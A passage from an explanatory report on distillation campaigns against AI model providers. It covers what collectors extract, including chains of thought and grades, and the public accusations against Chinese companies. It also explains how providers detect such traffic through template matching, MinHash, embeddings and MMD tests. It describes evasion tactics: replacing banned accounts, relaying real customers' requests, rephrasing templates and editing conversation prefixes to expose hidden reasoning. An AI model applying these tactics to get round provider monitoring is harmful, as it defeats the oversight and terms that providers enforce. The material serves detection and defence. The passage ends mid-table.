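# Prompt content and task coverage as signs of distillation in language model traffic

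## What distillation campaigns collect and what a provider can see

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Outsiders can do it too, because anyone who can send a model questions can save the answers. The companies that sell access to the strongest models forbid customers to train rival models on those answers. A distillation campaign is an organised effort to collect a model's outputs in bulk, without permission, and train another model on them.

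In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported three such campaigns against its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges across them, each consisting of a prompt and the model's response. To stop a campaign, a provider has to distinguish the campaign's traffic from that of ordinary customers, some of whom also send prompts in bulk. Part of the evidence is in how the prompts are worded and what tasks they request.

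### From one answer to a trained student

Suppose a collector asks a teacher model how long a 150-kilometre journey takes at 60 kilometres an hour. The teacher writes that 150 divided by 60 is 2.5, so the journey takes two and a half hours. The collector stores question and answer as a pair. Later the student model receives the same question and, at each point in the answer, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the student so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more probable. For a question x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training pushes down is

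L = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where p is the student's probability and the sum runs over all the tokens of the answer. L reaches zero only when the student gives every one of the teacher's tokens a probability of one.

A single pair barely changes the student, but after many thousands it learns habits that carry over to questions outside the collection, such as writing out the division before stating the result. Training a model to reproduce example responses is called supervised fine-tuning. The procedure is the same whether the examples come from paid human writers or a rival's model, but the rival's model produces them much faster.

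Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts. The student might answer the journey question eight times. A checking program gives one point to each attempt whose final answer is two and a half hours and zero to the rest, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely. This method doesn't require example answers, but it does require tasks and a way to score them. A short program can score arithmetic but not a legal memo, so developers often use a second model, called a reward model, as the judge.

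### Four things worth collecting

Plain answers are the obvious target, and they go into supervised fine-tuning as in the example above.

Reasoning is used at the same stage but teaches the student more. A student that sees the division behind "two and a half hours" can copy the method as well as the result. Developers call these written steps a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a pipeline at the Chinese company Alibaba that saved Claude's chains of thought and converted them into fine-tuning data for the company's Qwen models. Campaigns go to such trouble to get this reasoning because many providers withhold it or show only a summary.

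Developers can use a model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria). Developers can also use scores to discard weak examples before fine-tuning on the rest. Anthropic reported that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to score and filter training data.

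The last target is new tasks and records of a model carrying out tasks. A task that comes with a test can be used directly in reinforcement learning. An agent trajectory, the full record of a model's steps, tool calls and results on a job, can serve as a long worked example for fine-tuning. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solve them and build the tests. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct developers' working environments from recorded coding sessions. Anthropic says Xiaomi's campaign produced data for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

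So a campaign's requests only loosely indicate how it trains. A graded solution to a coding task could become a fine-tuning example, a source of reward, or the starting point for a new task, but the provider sees only the request.

### The parts of a request

Most bulk customers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. For example, if an airline runs a support assistant on another company's model, its software sends a system prompt, which contains standing instructions to act as the airline's assistant and follow certain rules. It also sends the user message, such as a passenger's complaint about a cancelled flight. The request includes tool definitions, which describe functions the model may call, such as one that looks up a booking, and the inputs each function needs. It also includes the conversation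 history, which consists of earlier messages, the model's replies, and the results of any tool calls.

A provider can read all of this, and each part provides a different kind of evidence. The airline writes its system prompt once and sends it with every request, so heavy repetition there is normal. Tool definitions show what sort of agent the customer is running. Incidental strings can reveal which program the customer is using. Anthropic says that DeepSeek checked the text of requests to its own service to recognise customers who were using coding programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode.

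Conversation history needs more caution because the customer's software supplies it. The model usually keeps no memory between requests, so the software resends the whole conversation each time and can cut, alter or invent turns. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi took sessions that its users had held with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to stop new API accounts from changing the system prompt, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation, because such edits are a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning.

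Some text is never available for analysis because some services operate under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not keep the content of exchanges. Anthropic describes a research platform that used such an arrangement to hide what its users were doing.

### Evidence outside the text

Content signals, which come from the text of prompts and the tasks they contain, are one of several kinds of evidence of distillation. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI told providers to look for anomalies in prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They recommended watching for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation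 of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory also lists groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details.

Anthropic relied on this outside evidence when it named the companies behind three distillation campaigns in February. It cites internet addresses, request metadata (data that accompanies a request, apart from its text), infrastructure, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing matched the company's published product plans. Anthropic said the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but it credits none of the three attributions to prompt text. Prompt content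 mainly helps a provider work out what traffic is for, while the other signals help identify who is behind it.

A provider needs evidence from prompts as well as from accounts and networks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the grey market through which people in China buy access to American models, often at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. The resellers, or "transfer stations", serve professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. An account on such a network breaks Anthropic's rules, but its user may only want help with a thesis. Account and network evidence won't separate that user from a distiller on the same network, but the prompts might.

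Accounts are also easy to replace. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing each account that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic moved to a second pool. A collector can keep using the same prompts after changing accounts, so a provider that has learned to recognise those prompts may recognise them again.

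Content signals will mostly miss collection that draws on ordinary customers' exchanges, because real people wrote the prompts for their own purposes and there may be nothing odd about them when they are collected. Resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell the logs, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of silently forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts, and of keeping at least some of the exchanges for training.

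### Why the unit is a body of prompts

Even prompts written for a distillation campaign tend to look harmless individually. In February, Anthropic published an example that approximates prompts it had seen. It tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning, which any consultancy might write. The prompt became evidence of distillation because hundreds of accounts working together sent tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at one narrow skill.

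Other kinds of misuse can also be hard to see in a single exchange. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The system prompt looked like ordinary roleplay, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money.

Looking at accounts one at a time helps only somewhat, because their volume doesn't always stand out. The February campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account. In a June letter to US lawmakers, which Uren summarises, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba, spread over more than 25,000 accounts. If all the accounts were active throughout, that is at most about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a working programmer can easily exceed. Volume was more conspicuous when Alibaba's traffic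 peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each.

The provider therefore has to decide which prompts to group together, and each method has a drawback. Grouping by account fails to separate distillation traffic from unrelated customers' prompts when a reseller sends both through the same accounts, as Anthropic says at least one did. Linking accounts by payment or network details captures more of a campaign, but also includes every unrelated customer who used the same reseller. A provider can also ignore senders and group prompts by shared wording, but then it includes everyone who copied a popular prompt from the internet. Under any of these methods, content signals depend on how repetitive the group's prompts are and which subjects they cover as a whole, which the provider can't determine from any single prompt.

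### The public record

OpenAI began complaining about distillation in early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that they had been targets, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic gave the most detail, naming three companies with a count for each and putting the number of fraudulent accounts at about 24,000. Anthropic named seven companies in September, and the US agencies named six on 8 September.

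| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 (exchanges) | Anthropic, September 2026 (exchanges) | NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | named |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | named |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named, no count | named |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July | named |
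| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | named |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | not named |
| SenseTime | not named | named, no count | not named |
| StepFun | not named | not named | named |

The counts can't be ranked because they cover such different periods. Alibaba's 151 million is also hard to reconcile with the 28.8 million in the June letter, since the two periods overlap. The figures can both be right if most of the traffic came after 5 June, or if Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

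The agencies' account is broader than Anthropic's but less precise. They say the six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

All of this comes from interested parties. Anthropic sells the model in question, and it used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. SecureWorld describes the advisory as part of a wider push by the US administration, and notes that its claim of likely Chinese government awareness is an inference without direct evidence. 三村 (2026), writing for a Japanese security site, notes in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど* that the agencies released neither the raw access logs behind their attributions nor full totals for each company. Anthropic has published counts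 and a few sample prompts, but outsiders cannot check how many of the 151 million exchanges a neutral examiner would also call distillation.

The two accounts are also not fully independent. The advisory repeats a detail from Anthropic's February post, that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. The advisory also makes at least one error of its own. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out after that period, in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in September.

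The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February claims when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The closest thing to a factual rebuttal came in July, after the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model for its Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically in a post that the company must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

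The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. Uren reported that Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would *restore* access to Fable after export controls were lifted, so customers had been able to use the model before. But Anthropic's own September account of Moonshot describes traffic that went overwhelmingly to its Opus models and does not mention Fable, which leaves a gap in the accusation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence against Moonshot.

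The Chinese government has answered more fully than the companies. In July, its Commerce Ministry said that the charges lacked any actual evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and remarked that the ministry was rejecting the accusation while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, the Foreign Ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry again called distillation a neutral and common technique and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and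 Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

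## Families of prompts built from one template

Someone who needs 50,000 training examples writes one set of instructions with a few empty slots, then runs a script that fills the slots from a list. The resulting prompts form a template family, meaning they share fixed wording and differ only in the slots.

The template's wording tends to stay the same once the script works. Another program has to extract the useful part of each response, so the instructions usually specify a format, and rewording them could break that program. A consistent format also gives the student model a single style to learn. Repeating the same opening also costs less, because a provider can store its processing of that passage and reuse it when the next request starts the same way, which is known as prefix caching.

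### Recipes for making training data

In December 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues introduced Self-Instruct, a method that later work followed. They started with a pool of 175 human-written tasks. Each request to OpenAI's GPT-3 used the same template, which listed eight tasks from the pool and had the model continue the list. The researchers added new tasks to the pool and used them as examples in later requests, until the pool held about 52,000 instructions. They then trained GPT-3 on its own output, so the same model was both teacher and student.

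Self-Instruct discarded any new task that overlapped too much with an existing one. This filter made the finished dataset varied, but it didn't change the requests the provider received, which all used the same template.

Alpaca, released by a Stanford group in March 2023, used the method to distill one model into another. The group had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand the same 175 tasks into 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500, and trained a small Meta model on them. The prompt began "You are asked to come up with a set of 20 diverse task instructions" and then gave a list of rules and three sample tasks. The samples counted toward the 20, so each request could yield 17 new examples. About 3,000 fully successful requests would have been enough for the whole dataset, so a provider watching only for high volume would have had little to notice.

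A month later, Can Xu and colleagues published Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model rewrites existing instructions. The fixed text gives the model the role of "Prompt Rewriter". In some versions, the model has to make the instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. In another, it has to write a new instruction in the same field but on a rarer subject. A harder version of the last section's question, about a 150-kilometre journey at 60 kilometres an hour, might add a 20-minute stop and a slower second half. Four rounds of rewriting, starting from Alpaca's instructions, produced about 250,000 instructions.

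The collector then sends the rewritten question to a model for an answer, and this second request may contain only the question. A collector who relies on templates can therefore still produce a good deal of traffic that contains no template.

Newer recipes often put the template around the question instead. In January 2025 the AI company Hugging Face started Open R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model in public. A sample script from the project wraps each maths problem in 18 words of instruction, including "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within", followed by a typesetting command that draws a box. The box lets a program find and check the answer. This was legitimate, since DeepSeek's licence allows others to distil R1.

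Prompts of this sort also appear in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they typed. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found 44,020 WildChat conversations that open with the same request for "synthetic data that captures *System 1* and *System 2* thinking". System 1 is a psychology term for fast, intuitive thought, and System 2 for slow, deliberate thought. The prompt also asks for creativity and "metacognitive reflection", and gives the model tags to put around each System 1 passage, presumably so that a script can cut the passages out. These conversations arrived in bursts between September 2024 and July 2025.

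### The data analyst prompt

The example Anthropic published in February is much less explicit. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge", followed by a request for insights, "not summaries or visualizations", based on real data and "complete and transparent reasoning". It has no visible slot, but it reads like a system prompt, so the changing part was probably a dataset or question in the next message.

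The instruction against summaries and charts is a little odd, because people usually want both from a data analyst. Written-out reasoning is more useful than a chart for training a language model. But a company whose own software draws the charts could send the same instruction.

The tens of thousands of variations that Anthropic reported came from hundreds of accounts, so each account may not have sent many. For example, 50,000 prompts from 500 accounts would average 100 each. The company lists "highly repetitive structures" as one hallmark of a distillation attack, together with heavy volume in a few areas and content that is especially valuable for training. It hasn't published the variations, so it's unclear whether they changed only the data in the slot or also rephrased the instructions. This matters for detection because rephrasing could remove most of the shared wording, which changing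 only the data leaves intact.

Alibaba's campaign was more rigid. According to Anthropic, its pipeline for collecting chains of thought added the same prompt to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before the final answer. A provider that has seen that prompt once can search for it directly, but finding a template nobody has identified yet is harder.

### From raw text to a template

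Suppose a provider receives these two prompts:

> You are an expert data analyst. Explain with complete reasoning why sales fell in March.

> You are an expert data analyst. Explain with complete reasoning why rents rose in Leeds.

The first step is to normalise the text. A program puts everything in lower case, strips out punctuation and extra spaces, and perhaps replaces numbers, dates and web addresses with placeholders. But if every number becomes the same placeholder, many unrelated arithmetic exercises become nearly identical.

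Next the program cuts each prompt into shingles, which are overlapping runs of words. With three-word shingles, the first prompt becomes "you are an", "are an expert", "an expert data" and so on. Each prompt has 15 words and therefore 13 shingles. Nine of these occur in both prompts, and each prompt has four of its own.

The Jaccard similarity of two sets of shingles, A and B, is the number they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

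J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here the score is 9 / (9 + 4 + 4) = 9/17, or about 0.53. Scores range from zero for prompts with no shingle in common to one for identical prompts.

Calculating this for every pair is impractical, since a million prompts make about 500 billion pairs. Andrei Broder devised a shortcut called MinHash in 1997 to find duplicate web pages for the search engine AltaVista. It uses a hash function, which turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. For each prompt, the program keeps only the smallest number. Each of the 17 distinct shingles in the example is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two prompts keep the same number if that shingle is one of the nine they share, and different numbers otherwise. The chance of a match is therefore 9/17, which is the Jaccard similarity.

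Repeating this with 100 hash functions reduces a prompt of any length to a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the two prompts, typically to within about five percentage points.

That makes each comparison cheap, but there are still 500 billion of them. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids nearly all of them by sorting the signatures into buckets. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts two prompts in the same bucket if they agree on every number in at least one band. Only prompts that share a bucket go on to a full comparison. If two prompts have similarity s, they agree on a whole band with probability s^r, so the chance that they share at least one bucket is

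P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 100 numbers in 20 bands of five, two prompts with similarity 0.8 agree on any one band with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. The chance that they agree on none of the 20 bands is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the method catches the pair with probability 0.9996. At similarity 0.3, the chance of agreeing on any one band is only 0.0024, and the method catches the pair about 5 percent of the time. The two analyst prompts have a similarity of 0.53, where the chance of detection rises steeply with similarity, and the method has a 57 percent chance of catching them. A provider can use longer bands to exclude more weak matches, or add bands to include more of them.

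After checking the candidates, the program links similar prompts into families. It has to limit the length of each chain of links, because prompt A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, even when A and C have almost nothing in common.

The last step is to recover the template by lining up the members of a family. Words that appear in the same order in nearly all of them are the fixed part, and whatever varies is a slot. Two members aren't enough, because in the example "in" would look like fixed text when it occurs in both "fell in March" and "rose in Leeds". A third prompt, about why customers left this spring, would correct the mistake. The result is one line of fixed text and a list of everything that has filled the slot.

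Prompts with long slots are harder to match. Suppose Open R1's 18-word wrapper surrounds maths problems of 60 words each. Two such prompts share 16 shingles, and each has 60 of its own, so their similarity is 16/136, or about 0.12. The settings above would catch the pair about once in 2,200 tries, although both prompts plainly come from one script. Comparing the system prompt separately from the user message helps, as does looking for long phrases that recur in thousands of prompts.

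Researchers who clean up chat logs often use a simpler method and group prompts by how they begin. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well models explain their own behaviour, grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. Hicke and Tomlinson required the first 500 characters to match exactly in at least 100 conversations. Matching the start of prompts is fast and makes few false matches, but it misses prompts from the same template when a name or date near the start differs. A 500-character rule would also miss the Open R1 wrapper, because the maths problem starts well before the 500th character.

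### Prompts that share meaning but not wording

The prompts "Why did revenue drop last quarter? Show your working" and "Explain the fall in sales from January to March and set out each step" request much the same thing but share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. A collector can have a language model rephrase a template thousands of times, and ordinary users often rephrase one another's prompts without meaning to.

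To catch paraphrases, a provider can use a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then groups prompts whose embeddings are close together. It would probably put the two questions about revenue in the same cluster.

Clustering prompts by their embeddings would also group many innocent questions about revenue, because an embedding mostly captures what a prompt is about, and customers with the same problem write about the same things. Tightening the cluster removes some of these false matches but also loses the looser paraphrases that embeddings were meant to catch. Clusters are also harder to check than template families. A reviewer can read a family's fixed text and immediately see why the prompts belong together, but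 the prompts in a cluster share only a vague subject.

A provider can also skip the clusters and ask whether a whole batch of prompts has drifted away from normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They embedded 1,500 incoming queries and an equally large batch of past innocent ones, and calculated

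MMD² = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the result is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the result is larger than comparisons between innocent batches usually produce, so it needs no examples of attacks. Collection prompts can look just like ordinary ones, so Liu and colleagues consider comparing raw text unreliable and chose embeddings instead.

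Across 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, the detector flagged 0.3 percent of batches with no attack queries and every batch made up entirely of them. It also flagged 59 percent of batches in which only one query in 20 came from the attacker. Attack queries that used templates or kept to one specialist field were easier to detect than those that drew on Wikipedia text.

But the innocent test batches came from the same pools as the batches used to set the threshold, and real traffic changes from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran an MMD test on 24 weeks of WildChat, treating each internet address as an account. The threshold was meant to produce a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but the actual rate was 11.6 percent. The test caught a campaign made of generated maths questions 60 percent of the time.

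Khilar attributes the difficulty of detecting campaigns to what the paper calls benign coordination. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same prompts from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week. Khilar's detectors look for accounts whose topics shift together. On 17 weeks not used to design them, they caught the maths campaign 86 to 100 percent of the time, with about 2 percent false alarms. The setting was favourable, though, because the simulated attackers controlled 14 to 50 percent of the observed accounts.

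It makes sense to search for templates with shingles first, because a person can verify the matches, and then use embeddings to look for reworded prompts from a family already under suspicion. Searching all traffic for clusters will mostly turn up homework and customer service prompts.

### How much ordinary traffic repeats itself

Much of the traffic in the logs that researchers can read comes from templates. In the full version of WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson counted 774 templates, which accounted for 39 percent of the conversations. Their percentages imply a total of about 3.2 million conversations, so roughly 1.25 million came from templates. This is probably an undercount, because their definition of a template is strict. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) started with 478,498 English conversations from an earlier, smaller version of WildChat and removed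 about a fifth of them as near-duplicates.

WildChat isn't typical, because access was free and people ran scripts through it that they would otherwise have had to pay for. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that it overrepresents heavy users. Still, its ten largest templates give a rare view of what mass-produced prompts are for. The counts below are Hicke and Tomlinson's, and the last column is a guess based on each template's opening words.

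| What the template requests | Conversations | Likely use of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from a character called Zexy in a gaming group chat | 200,698 | Messages for players |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 145,547 | Making pictures |
| Synthetic data showing System 1 and System 2 thinking | 44,020 | Training data |
| Checks and summaries of job advertisements (two templates) | 39,134 | A jobs website |
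| Russian texts about films and series | 33,691 | Web pages |
| Tidied ingredient lists and French translations of recipes (two templates) | 32,688 | A recipe service |
| Vietnamese questions and answers with step-by-step explanations | 21,045 | Training data or study material |
| Labels for names and concepts in financial text | 18,348 | A financial product or training data |

Only the System 1 template is explicitly for making synthetic data, and it accounts for 8 percent of these conversations. Adding the Vietnamese and financial templates, which may or may not be distillation, brings the share to 16 percent. Treating every large template in this list as distillation would therefore be wrong for at least five in six of these conversations.

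The Midjourney prompt is the only one of the ten templates that didn't come in bursts after September 2024. Its steady use is consistent with people copying it from one another. The bursts of the other templates coincided with jumps in the number of internet addresses, most of them new to the service. So automated users with no apparent interest in distillation may also spread one template over what look like many senders.

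People also repeat themselves when they write prompts by hand. In *MeanCache* (2024), 20 regular ChatGPT users ran a script over their own histories, and on average 31 percent of a user's queries closely resembled one they had sent before. This figure is only a rough indication because the sample was so small. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found high rates of duplication within each month on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from different models, both in exact wording and by embedding similarity.

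Paid API traffic is harder to study because providers don't publish customers' prompts. The largest public trace, released with *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), covers 6.12 billion requests to a company that hosts mostly open models. It has no prompt text, but for the last two months it records how much of each request the system could reuse from an earlier one through prefix caching. Most requests reused either almost nothing or almost everything. The researchers attribute this pattern mainly to conversations, in which software resends the whole history with each new message, though templates could produce a similar one. They also cite earlier work that found that such reuse is rare between different users. If that holds elsewhere, a long passage shared by unrelated accounts deserves more attention than the same passage repeated within one account.

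### Whose data fills the slots

Most commercial applications use a template with changing slots, so finding a family of prompts doesn't by itself show distillation. The provider also has to examine the instructions in the fixed text and the content of the slots.

The airline's support assistant from the last section uses a template whose fixed text names the airline, sets out the baggage rules and explains when to pass a complaint to staff. The slots hold whatever passengers typed, including spelling mistakes, flight numbers and angry remarks. Many passengers ask about the same cancelled flight on the same morning, but each reply is useful only to the passenger who asked, at the time they asked.

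A data-collection script tends to differ on each point. Its fixed text doesn't describe a particular business; an "expert data analyst" could work at any company. The slots hold complete, tidy questions from a dataset, usually with no follow-up, and traffic doesn't rise when a flight is cancelled. The provider can't see where the replies go, but the instructions may reveal it. For example, an airline has no reason to request 20 diverse task instructions or a harder version of a passenger's question.

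Prompts like these can also have ordinary purposes. A company might ask for 20 diverse questions to test its own assistant. A bank might ask for complete reasoning because an auditor will read it. Many firms send generic prompts because nobody took the time to write better ones. The Vietnamese template in WildChat asks for three questions and answers about a passage, with explanations for "the reader". This is a common way to make training data, but a teacher could use the same template to make a worksheet.

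The values that fill a template's slots are often better evidence than its fixed text. A provider can run the same MinHash comparison between those values and public datasets. Finding thousands of published maths exercises in the slots would rule out the airline explanation.

People who test models also send published maths exercises. Khilar simulated this by having 3 or 10 innocent accounts work through the test questions of GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems. This set off one of the detectors in 79 to 80 percent of weeks, as often as distillation did. Checking whether the same questions recur over time might help tell the two apart, though Khilar did not test this. GSM8K has only 1,319 test questions, so a collector soon needs fresh material, while an evaluator will run the same ones again for each new model.

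Research produces traffic that looks even more like distillation. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini classify the subject, purpose and outcome of nearly a million conversations from Microsoft's Copilot. Their template for subjects asks for a short explanation and then a label. The provider sees huge numbers of prompts that combine the same fixed text with other people's AI conversations and ask for reasoning. Hicke and Tomlinson used the output to chart how people use chatbots.

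Work by Naous and colleagues comes even closer to distillation. They gave GPT-4o a fixed prompt with three examples and had it summarise what the user wanted in each of 384,336 WildChat conversations. The summaries did go into training data, but the model being trained learned to imitate the user, and the summaries only told it what the user wanted. Whether that counts as distillation depends on how the student model used the summaries, which prompt analysis would not reveal.

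A template can also be a sign of fraud. Anthropic reported that the dating-app network from the last section generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks through throwaway accounts. The network used fixed instructions and thousands of invented characters, and it hid behind proxies. But the template's slots held messages from people looking for a date, and the replies went back to those people, so this was fraud rather than distillation.

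This reasoning fails when a campaign uses requests from real customers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek silently relayed requests from some users of coding programs to Claude. Such requests would contain a coding program's standard instructions, one of the most common templates a provider sees, and the slots would be filled with real work from people waiting for the answer.

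## How tasks are spread over subjects and difficulty levels

A collector can reword a template but still has to request whatever the student model needs to learn. A provider can therefore ignore the wording and measure task coverage, which is how the prompts are spread over subjects and difficulty levels.

Distillation prompts can cover subjects and difficulty levels systematically, or huge numbers of them can focus on a handful of valuable skills. The prompts of an office worker who uses a model for emails, spreadsheets and the occasional recipe fall between these extremes.

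### Sweeps

A general assistant has to handle questions on almost anything, so its training examples need to cover many subjects. Asking a teacher model for "diverse" questions doesn't reliably achieve this, because models tend to produce tasks that resemble the examples in the prompt. A collector can avoid this problem by listing subjects and working through the list.

*Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called GLAN for spreading tasks over subjects. GPT-4 drew up a taxonomy of human knowledge and skills, which human reviewers cut to 126 disciplines, from chemistry to retailing. The researchers then asked GPT-4 ten times per discipline what subjects a student should learn, which gave 100 to 200 subjects for each discipline. GPT-4 wrote a syllabus for every subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session.

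The exercises came from the syllabuses. For a basic question, a script picked one to five concepts from a single session and had a model write homework about them. For a harder question, it combined concepts from two sessions. A session with five concepts allows 31 combinations. Two such sessions allow 575 combinations of up to five concepts with at least one from each session. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, producing 10 million question-answer pairs, or roughly 500 per subject.

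Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 43.4 percent on the school maths problems of GSM8K before this training and 80.8 percent after it. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, its score rose from 53.9 to 81.1 percent. A version trained only on maths examples did nearly as well on GSM8K, at 77.7 percent, but scored 51.0 percent on the science questions. Someone training a student model for general use therefore has a reason to collect examples across many subjects.

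A collector can also vary who is asking. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, compiled a billion short descriptions of people from web data and put them into prompts. A model asked for a maths problem to suit a removal driver might write about a loaded van on a 150-kilometre journey, while a problem for a nurse might involve the flow rate of a drip. The first release included 50,000 maths problems, 50,000 logic problems and 50,000 user instructions made this way.

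The public code page for Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024) warns that querying a model at scale with such data creates a high risk that the model's capabilities "will be dumped and easily replicated".

Persona prompts make tasks harder to sort. A problem about a van and one about a drip belong to transport and medicine when sorted by setting, but both require the same sort of arithmetic. The same traffic will look broad if a provider records only the setting and concentrated if it records only the skill, so the provider needs to record both.

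Newer recipes rely less on a fixed list of subjects. SynthLLM, introduced by Microsoft researchers in 2025, starts from web documents in a chosen field. It extracts their concepts, links those that occur together, and combines linked concepts from different documents into new questions. *DeepPersona*, also from 2025, builds personas from a taxonomy of human attributes mined from thousands of real ChatGPT conversations. Prompts from recipes like these would probably fill a grid less evenly than GLAN's do, because documents and real conversations favour some subjects over others.

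### Concentration on a few skills

Most of the campaigns that providers have described seem to concentrate on a few kinds of task. Anthropic lists "massive volume concentrated in a few areas" among the hallmarks of a distillation attack, and says the February campaigns all targeted agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out multi-step work), tool use and coding. Companies that train language models already have broad training data from the web, so it makes sense for them to focus on the skills where they are behind.

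But Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek's campaign targeted "reasoning capabilities across diverse tasks". This fits the hallmark if "areas" means skills rather than subjects. A collector who wants examples of reasoning can request them on law, chemistry and train timetables, so labelling the prompts by subject will make the collection look broad even though every prompt targets the same skill.

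The US agencies describe the targets somewhat differently. The table sets their lists beside Anthropic's from February and September.

| Company | Targets according to Anthropic | Targets according to NSA, CISA and FBI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning across diverse tasks, grading, politically safe answers | Legal work, question answering, coaching, creative and occupational writing, agent functions |
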